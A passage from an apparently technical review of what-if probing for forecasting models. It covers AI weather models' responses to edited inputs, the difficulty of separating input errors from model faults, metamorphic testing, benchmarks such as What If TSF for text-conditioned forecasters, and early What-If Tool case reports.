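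Selz and Craig trace the failure to the training data. ERA5 is uncertain by about as much as their larger edits, so no pair of records in it could show how a disturbance 1,000 times smaller would grow. A check for off-distribution inputs would have missed this problem, because the edited weather was almost identical to real weather even though the training data didn't determine the correct response. Hakim and Masanam's edits were large and strange, but they set off processes that appear often in ERA5, such as storms forming and winds adjusting to pressure.

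A follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026), tested six AI models, including Pangu-Weather. None reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way, although some appeared to at first. GraphCast's forecasts spread apart quickly, which implied that forecasts become useless after about 15 days, close to ICON's 12 to 13. But the differences appeared evenly across the map as numerical noise, whereas in ICON they start in areas of heavy rain.

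The noise came largely from the hardware. AI models usually run on graphics processors at reduced precision, and the rounding errors can be larger than a tiny edit to the input. When Selz and Craig ran FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors instead, the fast growth disappeared. For GraphCast, the spread fell to about a fifth of its previous size.

Anyone who makes very small edits should therefore run the unedited input more than once. If the repeated baselines differ, the edit did not cause all of the forecast change. Rerunning won't always reveal rounding errors, because they can be the same every time, so it also helps to repeat the probe at higher precision or on different hardware. GraphCast's case shows why it is useful to check where a response occurs as well as how large it is.

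The failure probably matters little for everyday forecasts. Selz and Craig found no sign of harm, because uncertainty in the starting conditions outweighs the butterfly effect, though they think certain rare weather patterns may be an exception. The failure matters a good deal to scientists who use such a model to study how predictable the weather is.

### Inserting true temperatures into a drifted forecast

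In the experiments so far, researchers edited a state and considered where it should lead. Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, instead started with a wrong state and corrected part of it. They let four weather models run freely for 30 days from February 1, 2023, by which time the forecast errors had stopped growing. For the next 30 days, they replaced the forecast temperatures every six hours with those from a reconstruction of the actual weather, and left the winds and all other variables to the models.

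The design has an advantage over most what-if probes because the true outcome is known. The edit moves the input toward the weather that occurred, so the researchers can use the records for those 30 days to score every variable they did not change.

Warm layers of air are thicker than cold ones, so correct temperatures imply correct heights for the pressure surfaces. Differences in height drive the wind. A model that has learned these relations should therefore correct its heights and then its winds when given correct temperatures. Charney, Halem and Jastrow showed this effect in a physics-based model in 1969.

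Diggikar and colleagues scored each response as the percentage by which the insertion reduced the error of the free-running forecast. A negative score means that inserting true temperatures made the forecast of the other variable worse. The table gives scores at an altitude of about 5.5 kilometers.

| Model | East–west wind at 2°N | East–west wind at 60°N | Height of pressure surface, range over four latitudes |
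|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 52% | 33% | 66% to 82% |
| Prithvi WxC | 31% | 44% to 52% | 41% to 68% |
| FourCastNet V2 | 6% | 26% | 19% to 40% |
| GraphCast | −9% | 15% | −162% to 5% |

In three of the models, heights improved at every latitude tested, and generally by more than winds did, as expected from the order of the physical steps. GraphCast's heights got worse at three of the four latitudes. The improvements in the other three models also held up when Diggikar and colleagues added realistic measurement errors to the inserted temperatures, with global wind scores changing by at most 3.5 percentage points.

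The reference is less certain near the equator, where the link between pressure and wind is weak. The 1969 study found that temperatures could still determine the wind there, but only if they were accurate to about a quarter of a degree. A study in 2000 with a better simulator reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Diggikar and colleagues take the results for Aurora and Prithvi WxC as confirming the 1969 finding. Those results are weak support, because the learned models' own physics is in question and each model was run only once, from a single starting date. The researchers warn that differences of a few percentage points may be chance, and that GraphCast's free-running errors were already growing fast by day 40, which makes its scores harder to interpret.

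GraphCast's scores in the table also come from an easier test than Diggikar and colleagues first tried. GraphCast divides the atmosphere into 37 levels, and when they inserted true temperatures at all of them, the forecast broke down. By day 60, it predicted winds of nearly 1,900 meters per second high above the South Pole, more than five times the speed of sound. Inserting temperatures at all but the top 11 levels solved most of the problem. East–west winds then improved at every level they examined, by 11% to 35% on average, though heights still got worse at many levels.

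### Is a half-corrected state off-distribution?

One possible explanation is that the inserted temperatures created an input unlike any real weather. After 30 days of drift, the model's winds no longer match the real winds on that date, but the inserted temperatures are real. Outside the tropics, temperature and wind constrain each other closely, so this combination should be very improbable. The first insertion also creates a mismatch between time steps. Aurora, GraphCast and Prithvi WxC take two snapshots six hours apart as input, and at that point only the newer one has true temperatures, so the temperature pattern appears to change abruptly. From the next step on, both snapshots have true temperatures, and only the mismatch with the other variables remains.

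This is an interpretation rather than a finding of the study. Diggikar and colleagues come closest to it in a side experiment, where they inserted true values only over land or only over the ocean. Some forecasts got worse far from the edited area, which they consider consistent with a "physically inconsistent discontinuity" spreading outward from the boundary.

Their main results suggest that the mismatch alone can't explain GraphCast's instability. Aurora, FourCastNet V2 and Prithvi WxC also received mixed states, but the true temperatures brought their winds and heights closer to reality, which made the mixture more normal with each step. GraphCast stayed stable when the researchers inserted true winds or true heights at all 37 levels, although those states were also mixed. Something about high-altitude temperatures seems to have triggered the instability. The other three models have no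 levels above roughly 50 hectopascals, so they did not undergo the same test.

Diggikar and colleagues noticed that the largest anomaly lay near the South Pole, where GraphCast's internal grid maps every longitude to a single point. They also suggest that the model may not damp the disturbance before the next insertion six hours later, but they leave the cause open. A developer could test these explanations separately, for example by inserting the temperatures gradually to reduce the mismatch, or by inserting them everywhere except the polar regions.

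Whatever the cause, the breakdown is a fault in how GraphCast handles this procedure, and it matters to anyone who wants to feed it new measurements as they arrive. It is much weaker evidence about the model's ordinary forecasts, which start from a complete and consistent state and usually run for ten days rather than sixty.

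## Telling a wrong input from a wrong model

After a forecast fails, an analyst who knows the outcome can search for an edit to the input that would have produced the right forecast. Such an edit may correct a real error in the input. Sensors drift, clerks mistype figures, and weather models always start from a partly wrong input because nobody can measure the whole atmosphere. But the edit may instead compensate for a fault in the model, so even a small edit that works doesn't prove the input was at fault.

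### One error, many repairs

The small forecaster, 10 + 0.8 × last value + 2 × covariate, gives 100 when the last value is 100 and the recorded covariate is 5. Suppose the outcome is 106, so the forecast is 6 too low. The table shows three ways to remove the error.

| Repair | Covariate | Coefficient of covariate | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | 100 |
| Change the input | 8 | 2 | 106 |
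| Change the model | 5 | 3.2 | 106 |
| Change both | 6.4 | 2.5 | 106 |

Any covariate and coefficient with a product of 16 fit the outcome of 106 equally well. In the last repair, the new covariate alone raises the forecast by 2.8 and the new coefficient alone raises it by 2.5. Together they raise it by 6, which is more than the sum of 5.3, so the increase doesn't divide neatly between them.

Data from a second day can help. If the covariate is 10 and the last value is again 100, the original model forecasts 110 and the model with the coefficient of 3.2 forecasts 122. An outcome of 110 would suggest that someone misread the covariate on the first day. But if the sensor always shows 5 when the true value is 8, and 10 when it is 16, then a coefficient of 3.2 on the reading gives the same forecast every day as a coefficient of 2 on the true value. More forecasting data can't separate a faulty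 sensor from a wrong coefficient in this case, so someone has to measure the covariate with another instrument.

### The 2021 heatwave

A record heatwave struck the Pacific Northwest in late June 2021. GraphCast's ten-day forecast from June 20 missed it, predicting a trough of low pressure where a strong ridge of high pressure formed. In *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*, Vonich and Hakim (2024) looked for starting conditions that would have given the right forecast. They kept GraphCast's weights (its trained parameters) fixed and used gradient descent to adjust the starting conditions up to 100 times, to bring the forecast closer to the real outcome. This cut the ten-day error over the region by more than 90%.

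Vonich and Hakim then ran Pangu-Weather, a model with a different design, from the edited conditions. Its forecast also improved greatly, but was still about 3 to 5 degrees too cool in places. They concluded that faults in GraphCast accounted for little of the edit.

That result came from one heatwave and one other model. In *On the robustness of AI model forecast skill and initial condition uncertainty*, Miyawaki, Fei and colleagues (2025) ran eight AI models on the same heatwave, starting from these edited conditions and from another promising set taken from a physics-based forecast. The forecasts varied widely in accuracy. In a separate test with NeuralGCM, they found that more than one set of starting conditions led to an accurate long-range forecast. They suspect that the edits work by canceling model errors and may not bring the starting conditions closer to the truth.

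### Results for 732 start times

Vonich and Hakim revised their conclusion after a much larger test. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2026), they optimized GraphCast's starting conditions separately for each of 732 forecasts, two a day throughout 2020. They first fitted two days of weather and then extended the window in steps to 14 days, because a search over the full period at once tends to get stuck.

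The edits cut GraphCast's squared error at day ten by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. When Pangu-Weather started from the same edited conditions, its improvement peaked at 21%, on day four, and some of its forecasts got worse. GraphCast's improvement on day four was 62%, so about two-thirds of the benefit did not carry over to Pangu-Weather.

GraphCast's faults may not explain all of that loss, because several differences between the two models would each weaken even a perfect correction. Pangu-Weather can use only one of GraphCast's two input snapshots, and it doesn't take in vertical wind or rainfall. Its grid is also finer, so Vonich and Hakim had to interpolate the edited conditions.

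There is also some evidence that the edits corrected real errors in the input. They were about as large as the usual uncertainty in starting conditions. On average, they strengthened the tropical circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather-balloon measurements suggest that part of this circulation is too weak in ERA5, the source of the starting conditions. But adding the average edit to every forecast's starting conditions reduced the error by only 1% to 2%. Nearly all the improvement came from adjustments specific to each start time, which are much harder to check against an independent record.

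Vonich and Hakim think their edits are unlikely to be adversarial examples, partly because the forecast from each edited input has to reproduce 56 successive snapshots of the weather rather than flip a single label. This requirement makes a meaningless edit harder to find, but it doesn't rule out an edit that offsets a persistent fault in GraphCast, since such an edit would improve the forecast's match to many snapshots at once.

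Meteorologists had encountered the same ambiguity two decades earlier with physics-based models. In *The structure and realism of sensitivity perturbations and their interpretation*, Isaksen, Fisher and Andersson (2004) corrected starting conditions to reduce two-day forecast errors, using three definitions of the size of a correction. The three sets of corrections improved forecasts for days two to seven by similar amounts, but they looked very different and in places had opposite signs. For roughly the first 12 hours, the corrected forecasts also fitted observations worse than the original forecasts, which is hard to explain if the corrections brought the starting conditions closer to the truth. Isaksen, Fisher and colleagues (2005) added in the journal version that more rounds of optimization made this early misfit worse.

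### Repairing the weights instead

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting conditions fixed and changed the model. They used low-rank adaptation, which adds a simple correction to each table of weights. A table with 1,000 rows and 500 columns has 500,000 entries. The simplest correction, called rank-1, multiplies each number in a list of 1,000 by each number in a list of 500, so the search has to find only 1,500 numbers.

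They fitted a separate correction for each of 36 start dates in 2017. Rank-1 corrections to 64 tables, using about 90,000 numbers (0.25% of GraphCast's weight count), cut the day-ten error by 86%. Editing the starting conditions for the same dates cut it by about as much. Correcting a single table, using 1,536 numbers, cut the day-ten error by 71% but made the six-hour forecast slightly worse.

Each correction fits one ten-day stretch of weather that the researchers already knew, so the corrected models are not better versions of GraphCast. Such a tiny change was enough, which shows how easy it is to fit a known outcome.

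Next, Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions and the weights together. They penalized each correction to control how much of the change went into each, and tried 11 settings. They measured the error in the height of the pressure surface about 5.5 kilometers up, averaged over ten days. This measure doesn't square the errors in the final score, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with those from the 732 start times. The combined corrections reduced the error by 74% when nearly all the change was in the weights, about 80% at intermediate settings, and 77% when nearly all of it was in the starting conditions. GraphCast's accuracy therefore gave almost no reason to prefer one explanation over another.

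As in the small forecaster, the separate effects of the two corrections did not sum to their combined effect. At one intermediate setting, the input correction and the weight correction achieved a total of 41% when applied separately and 79% when applied together.

Correcting only the input improved GraphCast's forecasts by 29% in the balanced setting and by 75% in the setting that relied almost entirely on the starting conditions. Pangu-Weather's improvement rose only from 8% to 13%, so most of the extra correction helped only GraphCast.

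### Keeping only input corrections that help both models

Vonich and Hakim then made Pangu-Weather part of the search. They removed the penalties and repeated the following steps:

1. Use GraphCast's gradients to propose a small change to the starting conditions and a small change to the weights.
2. Test the proposed starting conditions in both models, adding up each model's errors over ten days.
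3. If both models improve on their previous best, keep the input change.
4. If only GraphCast improves, discard the input change and keep the weight change.
5. If GraphCast does not improve, keep neither change, even if Pangu-Weather does.

The weight changes apply only to GraphCast, not to Pangu-Weather. The reasoning is that a real error in the starting conditions should worsen both models' forecasts, so correcting it should improve both. A change that helps only GraphCast more likely compensates for a fault in GraphCast, which should be corrected in its weights.

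For each date, the researchers ran 200 rounds that fitted five days of weather and 200 that fitted ten. In the five-day rounds, they kept the input change 17% of the time, the weight change 45% and neither 38%. In the ten-day rounds, the shares were 10%, 22% and 68%, and for most dates the search eventually stalled because few further changes helped Pangu-Weather.

The table shows the average error reduction from the input corrections alone.

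| Model | Without the second-model check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 79% | 31% |
| Pangu-Weather | 14% | 21% |
| Gap between them, in percentage points | 64 | 10 |

(The gap of 64 reflects rounding.) Adding the weight correction brought GraphCast's improvement back to 75%, close to the 79% from the unchecked search. The check reduced GraphCast's accuracy only slightly but moved much of the repair from the input to the weights.

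The narrower gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the narrowing came from GraphCast's fall of 48 points, and a search that changed nothing would have closed the gap completely. Pangu-Weather's rise of 7 points is more interesting, but the search had selected changes because they reduced Pangu-Weather's error on those same dates, so Pangu-Weather was no longer an independent test. A third model would be a better test. On half the dates, the unchecked search did better for Pangu-Weather if the researchers stopped it at the right moment. Part of the benefit may therefore come from stopping before the edits fit GraphCast too closely.

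The remaining gap of 10 points is also hard to interpret. It may partly reflect undetected faults specific to GraphCast, but Pangu-Weather's original forecasts were more accurate and so had less room for improvement.

A developer also can't read the weight correction as a description of what is wrong with GraphCast. Without its matching input correction, it improved the forecast by 7% on day one but made it 9% worse by day five. Vonich and Hakim suggest that it may depend on the weather on that particular date, or may be overfitted. When they allowed a different weight correction for each forecast day, GraphCast's training error over ten days fell by 87%, compared with 76% for a single correction. They say they can't tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins. This also made them less sure of their earlier claim that the success of the edited starting conditions shows that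 the weather is predictable for 30 days.

### Faults that both models share

Two models can agree because they make the same mistake. For example, a second small forecaster, 20 + 0.7 × last value + 2 × covariate, also gives 100 for the original input. Suppose the recorded covariate of 5 was correct, but both models should have had a coefficient of 3.2 on the covariate. Raising the covariate to 8 brings both forecasts to the outcome of 106, so the edit passes the check even though the original input was correct.

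GraphCast and Pangu-Weather both learned from ERA5, so they could well share faults. ERA5 also supplied the starting conditions and the outcomes for scoring the forecasts, so its errors could influence the corrections. In the larger study, Vonich and Hakim repeated 12 optimizations using MERRA-2, another reconstruction of past weather, as both input and target, and got equal or slightly larger improvements. The method therefore also works with data other than ERA5, but this test couldn't show which corrections were real.

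Independent measurements would provide a stronger check. *Analysis of optimal atmospheric predictability using machine learning-based forecasting models* (Brunstein, Lessig and colleagues, 2025) outlines a plan to compare optimized starting conditions over Europe with weather observations and detailed regional reconstructions. For example, if an edit that warms the air over Paris by a degree corrects a real error in the input, thermometer readings there should be closer to the edited temperature than to the original.

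### When neither is plainly wrong

Sometimes the input and the model are each sound but don't match. Weather services' own estimates of the state of the atmosphere differ systematically from ERA5, so a model trained on ERA5 tends to lose accuracy when it starts from one of them. To address this, Subich (2024), in *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis*, fine-tuned GraphCast on two and a half years of Canadian data. Starting from Canadian conditions in 2023, which were not in the training data, the fine-tuned model clearly beat both the original GraphCast and Canada's physics-based forecast.

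This is a more convincing repair than a correction fitted to one date, because it worked on new cases. It still doesn't show that the original weights were faulty, since they suited the data they were trained on. Subich also retrained a copy of GraphCast on recent ERA5 data, and its forecasts improved too, so part of the gain probably came from newer data.

A similar mismatch could occur when a hospital buys a blood analyzer with a different calibration, or when a retailer's new accounting system records returns on a different day. The remedy is to convert the new figures to the old scale or retrain the model. Editing individual records until their forecasts are right would only hide the mismatch.

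### Suspected data errors in business and medicine

The ambiguity is usually worse outside weather forecasting because there is less data to match. An edit to a weather model's input has to reproduce a detailed global map at many successive times, while an edit to a sales model's input may have to match only one weekly total. Changing almost any input that affects the sales forecast can do that.

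For example, suppose a model forecasts a patient's blood sugar after a meal as 60 + 2 × grams of carbohydrate. The patient reports 40 grams, the model forecasts 140, and the reading is 180. A report of 60 grams would correct the forecast, but so would a coefficient of 3 for this patient. If the patient always reports two-thirds of what they eat, a wrong report and a wrong coefficient explain every meal equally well.

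The choice affects later what-if probes. With the coefficient of 3, the model correctly forecasts blood sugar from this patient's reports. But lowering the carbohydrate input by 10 grams lowers the forecast by 30, while eating 10 grams less would lower the patient's blood sugar by only 20. Weighing a meal would show whether the patient's reports are wrong, just as a second thermometer could show whether a weather station's readings are wrong.

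A second model is useful here only if it takes the same input but is unlikely to share the first one's faults. Two sales models trained on the same company's records may both be distorted by the same missing returns, and two blood-sugar models trained on patients' own reports may both have adjusted to underreporting. A model trained on weighed meals would be a better check, because its coefficient would not already compensate for the third that patients leave out.

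## Benchmarks that test the direction and size of forecast changes

People often know something about how a forecast should respond to an edit, even when the reference response is unknown. For example, colder weather should raise the forecast price of gas, even colder weather should raise it more, and news about a library catalog should not change it. A tester can write down these relations, edit the input and check whether the forecasts satisfy them.

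### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers use this approach, which they call metamorphic testing, for programs whose correct output is too hard to work out. Suppose a program calculates the correlation between two columns of a million numbers. Checking the answer by hand is impractical, but swapping the columns must leave it unchanged. If the answer changes, the program has a bug, even though the tester doesn't know the correct correlation. *TimeGym* (2021), a paper on debugging time-series models, reports that Xie and colleagues drew up 11 relations that users would generally expect machine-learning systems to satisfy.

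Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster*, tested a working program that forecasts memory and processor use to warn of computer outages. One of their 19 relations concerns adding a constant, such as 309, to every value in the training and test data and retraining the network. The program rescales each value before training:

rescaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

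If the data run from 0 to 400, a value of 100 scales to 0.25. Adding 309 to every value changes the range to 309 to 709 and the value to 409, which also scales to 0.25. The network therefore trains on the same numbers as before, and its forecast should rise by 309.

Retraining makes this test noisier than probing a single trained model. In ten runs of a reference version on identical data, the forecast for the same input ranged from 33.3 to 83.2. Dwarakanath and colleagues suggest reporting a bug if a retrained model's result falls outside 63.4 to 81.6, the 95% confidence interval for the average forecast. That range is too narrow to judge a single run, because two of the ten unaltered runs fall outside it.

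The relations still exposed eight previously unknown issues in the working program, which had already gone through the usual accuracy checks. The team also planted 44 bugs in the reference version by altering lines of code, and the relations caught 29 of them.

Most of these relations follow from how the code should handle numbers, so a program can satisfy them and still forecast outages badly. Testing what a model has learned about the world requires relations about the world, which are less certain.

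### River models and the experts' expectations

Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*, tested relations of this kind on models that predict river flow from weather. They separately raised all rainfall by 10% and the temperature by 1 °C. They expected more rain to increase the flow. In low, warm river basins, they expected warming to reduce the flow because more water evaporates. In high, snowy basins, they expected warming to increase the flow at first, as snow melts earlier, and then reduce it because the snow runs out sooner.

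Extra rain usually raises a river's flow, but it can also lower it briefly. A larger flood travels faster, so its peak can pass earlier and leave the river lower for a time than it would have been without the extra rain. A correct model would therefore fail a test that required extra rain to increase flow at every moment.

The study compared an LSTM trained on 671 US basins with two conventional models built from simplified hydrological equations. Reichert and colleagues chose 12 basins where all three models fitted past flows well. After the rain edit, all three predicted higher flow, as expected. After the temperature edit in low-elevation basins, the conventional models mostly predicted lower flow, but the LSTM often predicted higher flow, especially during floods.

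Reichert and colleagues then retrained the LSTM on smaller sets of basins. As they removed more of the high basins, its temperature response moved closer to that of the conventional models. When they trained it on only the 211 basins below 300 meters, the response was almost always negative. The direction of the forecast change therefore depended on which other basins were in the training data, even though the original LSTM predicted past flows very well.

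This result suggests a fault in the LSTM but doesn't prove one, because the reference is only an expectation. The conventional models and the experts rely on similar hydrological knowledge, so their agreement is weak evidence that the expectation is right. The LSTM might have learned from warmer basins how soil and vegetation change with temperature, which the conventional models leave out. A forecast can also move in an unexpected direction and be correct, as with the hotel whose bookings rise with its prices.

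Reichert and colleagues distinguish four outcomes:

| Do the forecasts meet the expectation? | Do the models agree? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | More reason to trust the response |
| Yes | In direction but not in size | The test can't show which size is right |
| Only for some models | No | Some models or their training probably need revision |
| No | Yes | The models share a fault, or the experts are wrong |

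In the high basins, all the models responded to both edits in the expected direction, but the LSTM's responses were generally smaller and smoother. When every model's response contradicts the experts' expectations, Reichert and colleagues recommend looking for mechanisms the experts overlooked as well as faults the models share.

### Written scenarios in What If TSF

Jang and colleagues built their benchmark, What If TSF, for forecasters that accept written scenarios. A model receives 24 past values, a background text about what moves the series, and a scenario, and it forecasts the next 20 values. The history and background stay fixed while the scenario varies, and the forecast change is the forecast with the scenario minus the forecast without one. The benchmark applies four tests, in which R is the signed average of the changes over the 20 steps and A is the average of their absolute values:

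| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Direction | R has the expected sign and is larger than a set tolerance |
| Contrast | R for an upward scenario exceeds R for the opposite scenario by more than the tolerance |
| Intensity | A stronger version of a scenario moves R further in the expected direction, by more than the tolerance |
| Restraint | A for an irrelevant scenario is no larger than the tolerance |

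The tolerance is a tenth of the typical change from one observation to the next. It comes to 1 cent for the price of natural gas, 0.02 points for an index of the US dollar, and 0.1 percentage points for a political party's support in the polls.

For example, suppose a moderate cut in gas deliveries raises a model's average price forecast by 5 cents, and a large cut raises it by 20 cents. Both cuts pass the direction test, and together they pass the intensity test. If a large increase in deliveries raises the forecast by 2 cents, it fails the direction test, because the price should fall. But the large cut and the large increase pass the contrast test as a pair, since their forecasts differ by 20 − 2 = 18 cents, well above the tolerance.

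The benchmark has 114 starting points, with 38 each in energy, economy and politics. Each has a scenario describing what really happened, 24 to 30 invented alternatives and three irrelevant scenarios. In one irrelevant scenario, a university library corrects publication dates in its manuscript catalog. Together, the starting points and scenarios produce 6,954 tests of the four relations.

The starting points are atypical because Jang and colleagues kept only periods when three numerical forecasters all missed the outcome in the same direction for most of the horizon and when news or official reports described relevant events.

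### Who decides what should happen

In each domain, one expert wrote the alternative scenarios and the expected relations with help from a language model. Two other experts then judged the relations without seeing the proposed answers. They agreed with each other on 94% of the directions and 84% of the intensity rankings. After discussion, they dropped six of the 141 relations and clarified 23. One dropped relation compared two levels of pipeline damage that both stopped all gas delivery, so there was no reason to expect different prices.

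The experts then checked the remaining direction and intensity relations at every starting point in their domain, 5,130 combinations in all, and rejected none. This may be because the relations were carefully worded or because the experts rarely looked for exceptions. The relations are based on expert judgment and have not been confirmed by market or election results.

Careful wording also makes the direction test easier. The pipeline scenarios state that less gas "actually reaches the hub", and the background text explains that less available gas generally pushes prices up. A language model can combine the two sentences to work out the direction, even if it has little skill at forecasting. Passing the test is therefore only modest evidence that the model understands the gas market, though failing it is fairly strong evidence that the model doesn't.

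### Results on the relations

Jang and colleagues tested three language models that write out forecasts directly and two systems that combine text with a numerical forecaster. Of the two systems, MoiraiAgent uses GPT-4o with Chronos-2, and DoubleCast connects a language model to an earlier Chronos model. The table shows the percentage of tests passed, averaged over the three domains. The last column is for matched real cases.

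| Model | Direction | Contrast | Intensity | Restraint | Overall | Gain on matched cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 68% | 54% | 71% | 66% | −5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 81% | 78% | 65% | 80% | 76% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 85% | 74% | 85% | 83% | 11% |
| DoubleCast | 89% | 82% | 68% | 66% | 76% | 18% |
| MoiraiAgent | 90% | 84% | 77% | 72% | 81% | 18% |

These language models are old by late 2026. Jang and colleagues chose models whose knowledge ends in 2023 so that none could have read about the benchmark's events, which begin in January 2024. They also replaced GPT-5.1, which MoiraiAgent normally uses, with GPT-4o. The scores are therefore useful for seeing how the tests can separate different kinds of failure, but they are a poor guide to current models.

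MoiraiAgent passed 90% of the direction tests but changed its forecast too much in 28% of the restraint tests. Random variation explains only a small part of these restraint failures. When Jang and colleagues compared repeated MoiraiAgent forecasts without any scenario, the difference exceeded the restraint tolerance in 3.5% to 7% of comparisons, depending on the domain. Of the restraint tests that MoiraiAgent failed at least once in three runs, it failed about 80% in all three.

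The comparison with GPT-4o is less fair. The three directly prompted models, including GPT-4o, were instructed to rely on the history and background if a scenario is unrelated to the target. DoubleCast and MoiraiAgent were not, because Jang and colleagues wanted to test how they handle relevance by themselves. GPT-4o's lead on restraint may come partly from that instruction. Its overall lead also depends on restraint, since averaging only direction, contrast and intensity puts MoiraiAgent ahead, at 83.5% against 82.1%. Each domain had only three irrelevant texts, so the restraint scores are weak evidence about other kinds of distraction.

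Accuracy was only loosely related to sensible responses. Giving MoiraiAgent the scenario that actually happened cut its squared error by 13% on average and improved its forecast at 67% of the starting points. At those points, MoiraiAgent failed about 25% of the restraint tests, compared with about 35% at the others. A developer who checked only whether the real scenario improved the forecast would have missed many of the failures.

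### Size against matched real cases

The four relations set no upper limit on the response to a relevant scenario. If a supply cut should raise the price by 5 cents, a forecast that rises by 50 passes the direction test. Jang and colleagues therefore looked for real periods when a similar event occurred after a similar price history. They measured how far each outcome departed from the model's forecast without a scenario, and compared that departure with the forecast change at the original starting point:

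gain = 100 × (1 − squared mismatch of the forecast change / squared mismatch of making no change)

GPT-4o scored higher than DoubleCast and MoiraiAgent on the relations, but its gain was only 11%, compared with roughly 18% for the other two. Mistral's negative gain means that its forecasts would have matched the real cases better if they had been left unchanged.

Even the best possible response would not normally reach a gain of 100%, because similar events have different outcomes. Suppose three matched cases departed from the forecast by +2, +5 and −1. Leaving the forecast unchanged gives an average squared mismatch of 10. The best single response is the average departure, +2, which reduces the mismatch to 6, a gain of 40%. The low gains in the table therefore don't show how much of the mismatch is due to model error.

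A constant bias cancels out of a forecast change, but not out of this comparison, because each departure in the matched cases is an outcome minus a forecast. If a model's forecasts are always 2 too low, every departure is 2 too high, and the model would appear to respond too weakly even if it responded correctly.

The main limitation is the small number of cases. Jang and colleagues found enough matches for only 20 combinations of starting point and scenario, each with three or four real cases. Energy had only three of these combinations but has a third of the weight in the overall gain. DoubleCast and MoiraiAgent led in all three domains, which makes their lead more credible, but the sample is still small for judging the size of a response.

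### Simulated futures and learned scores in TADiff

Simulated data avoid the need for matched cases. Gu and colleagues generated 14,000 series from formulas to test TADiff, their model for forecasting from a history and a text. The type of trend, the noise level and the vertical offset stay the same from the history to the future. The text describes only the features that can change, which are the trend's direction, the number of cycles and local features such as peaks. Because the formulas can produce a future for any text, they could calculate an ordinary forecast error for futures that differ from the history.

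On these simulated series, TADiff had an average absolute error of 0.54, the lowest of nine models but only slightly below IATSF's 0.55. IATSF had the lower squared error, 0.48 against 0.51. These errors reflect size and timing as well as direction, which is a clear advantage over a pass or fail on direction. But the text for each series describes the shape of the series itself, so the test measures how well a model follows a description. In What If TSF, the text describes an event, and the model has to work out its effect on the series.

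For real data, Gu and colleagues paired histories with texts from other records. They trained a separate model on real pairs to score consistency with the history and with the text. To check this model, they gave it a real future and had it pick the matching text or history from three candidates, where guessing would be right 33% of the time. It picked the right text 78% to 98% of the time. It picked the right history 80% to 92% of the time on three datasets but only 55% on ETTm1, a dataset from electricity transformers, so the history score is less reliable there.

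Gu and colleagues also fine-tuned TADiff to raise these scores, which makes the evaluation circular. Their comparison suggests that the fine-tuning had little effect on the ranking. On ETTm1, TADiff's text score was 148.7 with fine-tuning and 146.7 without it, and the best rival scored 141.0. But on traffic data, fine-tuning raised the average absolute error from 0.31 to 0.35 for futures that really happened, so a higher score did not mean a more accurate forecast. The scores also have no natural units, so a user can't tell from a difference between 141 and 149 whether the forecast rose by too much or too late.

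### Responses to an edited covariate

Many forecasting models take numbers instead of written scenarios. *Chronos-2* (2026), which presents one such model, includes examples in which the user explores business scenarios by setting future customer numbers to a stable average, 20% higher or 20% lower. These examples are only qualitative.

A model's response can also depend on whether the user supplies future values of a covariate. Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave Chronos-2 a random series to forecast, along with a covariate that copied it. The forecast was nearly perfect when the covariate included future values, but Chronos-2 failed to use the same information when it came from a covariate that ran ahead of the target and ended at the present. A model that responds strongly to future values might therefore barely respond to an edit to past values.

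*Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (Won, 2026) measured the size of forecast responses to input changes on simulated systems where the correct responses were known. Chronos-2's forecasts moved in the right direction, but by only 33% to 80% of the correct amount. Part of the shortfall comes from arcsinh, a function Chronos-2 applies to compress large values. It turns an input 1 standard deviation above the average into 0.88, but one 10 standard deviations above into only 3.0. The compression doesn't explain why the responses also had the wrong shape over time.

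Two other forecasters, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS, barely changed their forecasts. In their default settings, they relate the target only to covariate values from the same time step, so they miss effects that take time to appear. Using only same-step values may be why TabPFN-TS did so well in the tests by Berthelier and colleagues, where the target depended on covariates from the same hour.

The small forecaster shows what a direction test would miss. We raise its covariate from 5 to 8 for the first step only and treat its response as correct. The other rows are hypothetical models.

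| Response | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +6 | +4.8 | +3.84 | +4.88 |
| Correct shape, one-third of the size | +2 | +1.6 | +1.28 | +1.63 |
| Same step only | +6 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Two steps late | 0 | 0 | +6 | +2 |

All four responses have a positive average, so all would pass a direction test with a small tolerance. A model that shrinks every response to a third of its size can also pass the contrast and intensity tests, and the shrinking makes the restraint test easier to pass. Jang and colleagues suggest adding checks for specific time windows where the scenario and domain knowledge justify them. These checks would catch the late response, but detecting the shrunken one requires a reference for how large the response should be.

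Won also repaired the responses by training the model for another 26 minutes on 3,000 simulated series. As Bai notes, this made the model worse at forecasting a series from its own history, and mixing real series into the training did not prevent the decline.

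## Case reports and user studies

A what-if probe reveals a fault only if someone chooses a suitable edit, has some idea of how the forecast should respond, and notices when it responds differently. The evidence on how well people do this comes from case reports, small studies with professionals and a few controlled experiments. In most of them, researchers tested tools they had built themselves.

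### Three cases from the What-If Tool

Wexler and colleagues describe a machine-learning researcher at a large technology company who used the What-If Tool to examine a regression model already in use. The researcher loaded 2,000 records, edited some by hand and then looked at the partial dependence plots. For one feature, the plot was flat for every record the researcher inspected. The researcher had expected this feature to have a large effect, so they checked the code and found a bug that had for some time kept the feature from reaching the model.

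Probes reveal a missing response more easily than any other fault because the user needs to know very little to spot it. The table shows this with the small forecaster, 10 + 0.8 × last value + 2 × covariate, when the user raises the covariate from 5 to 8.
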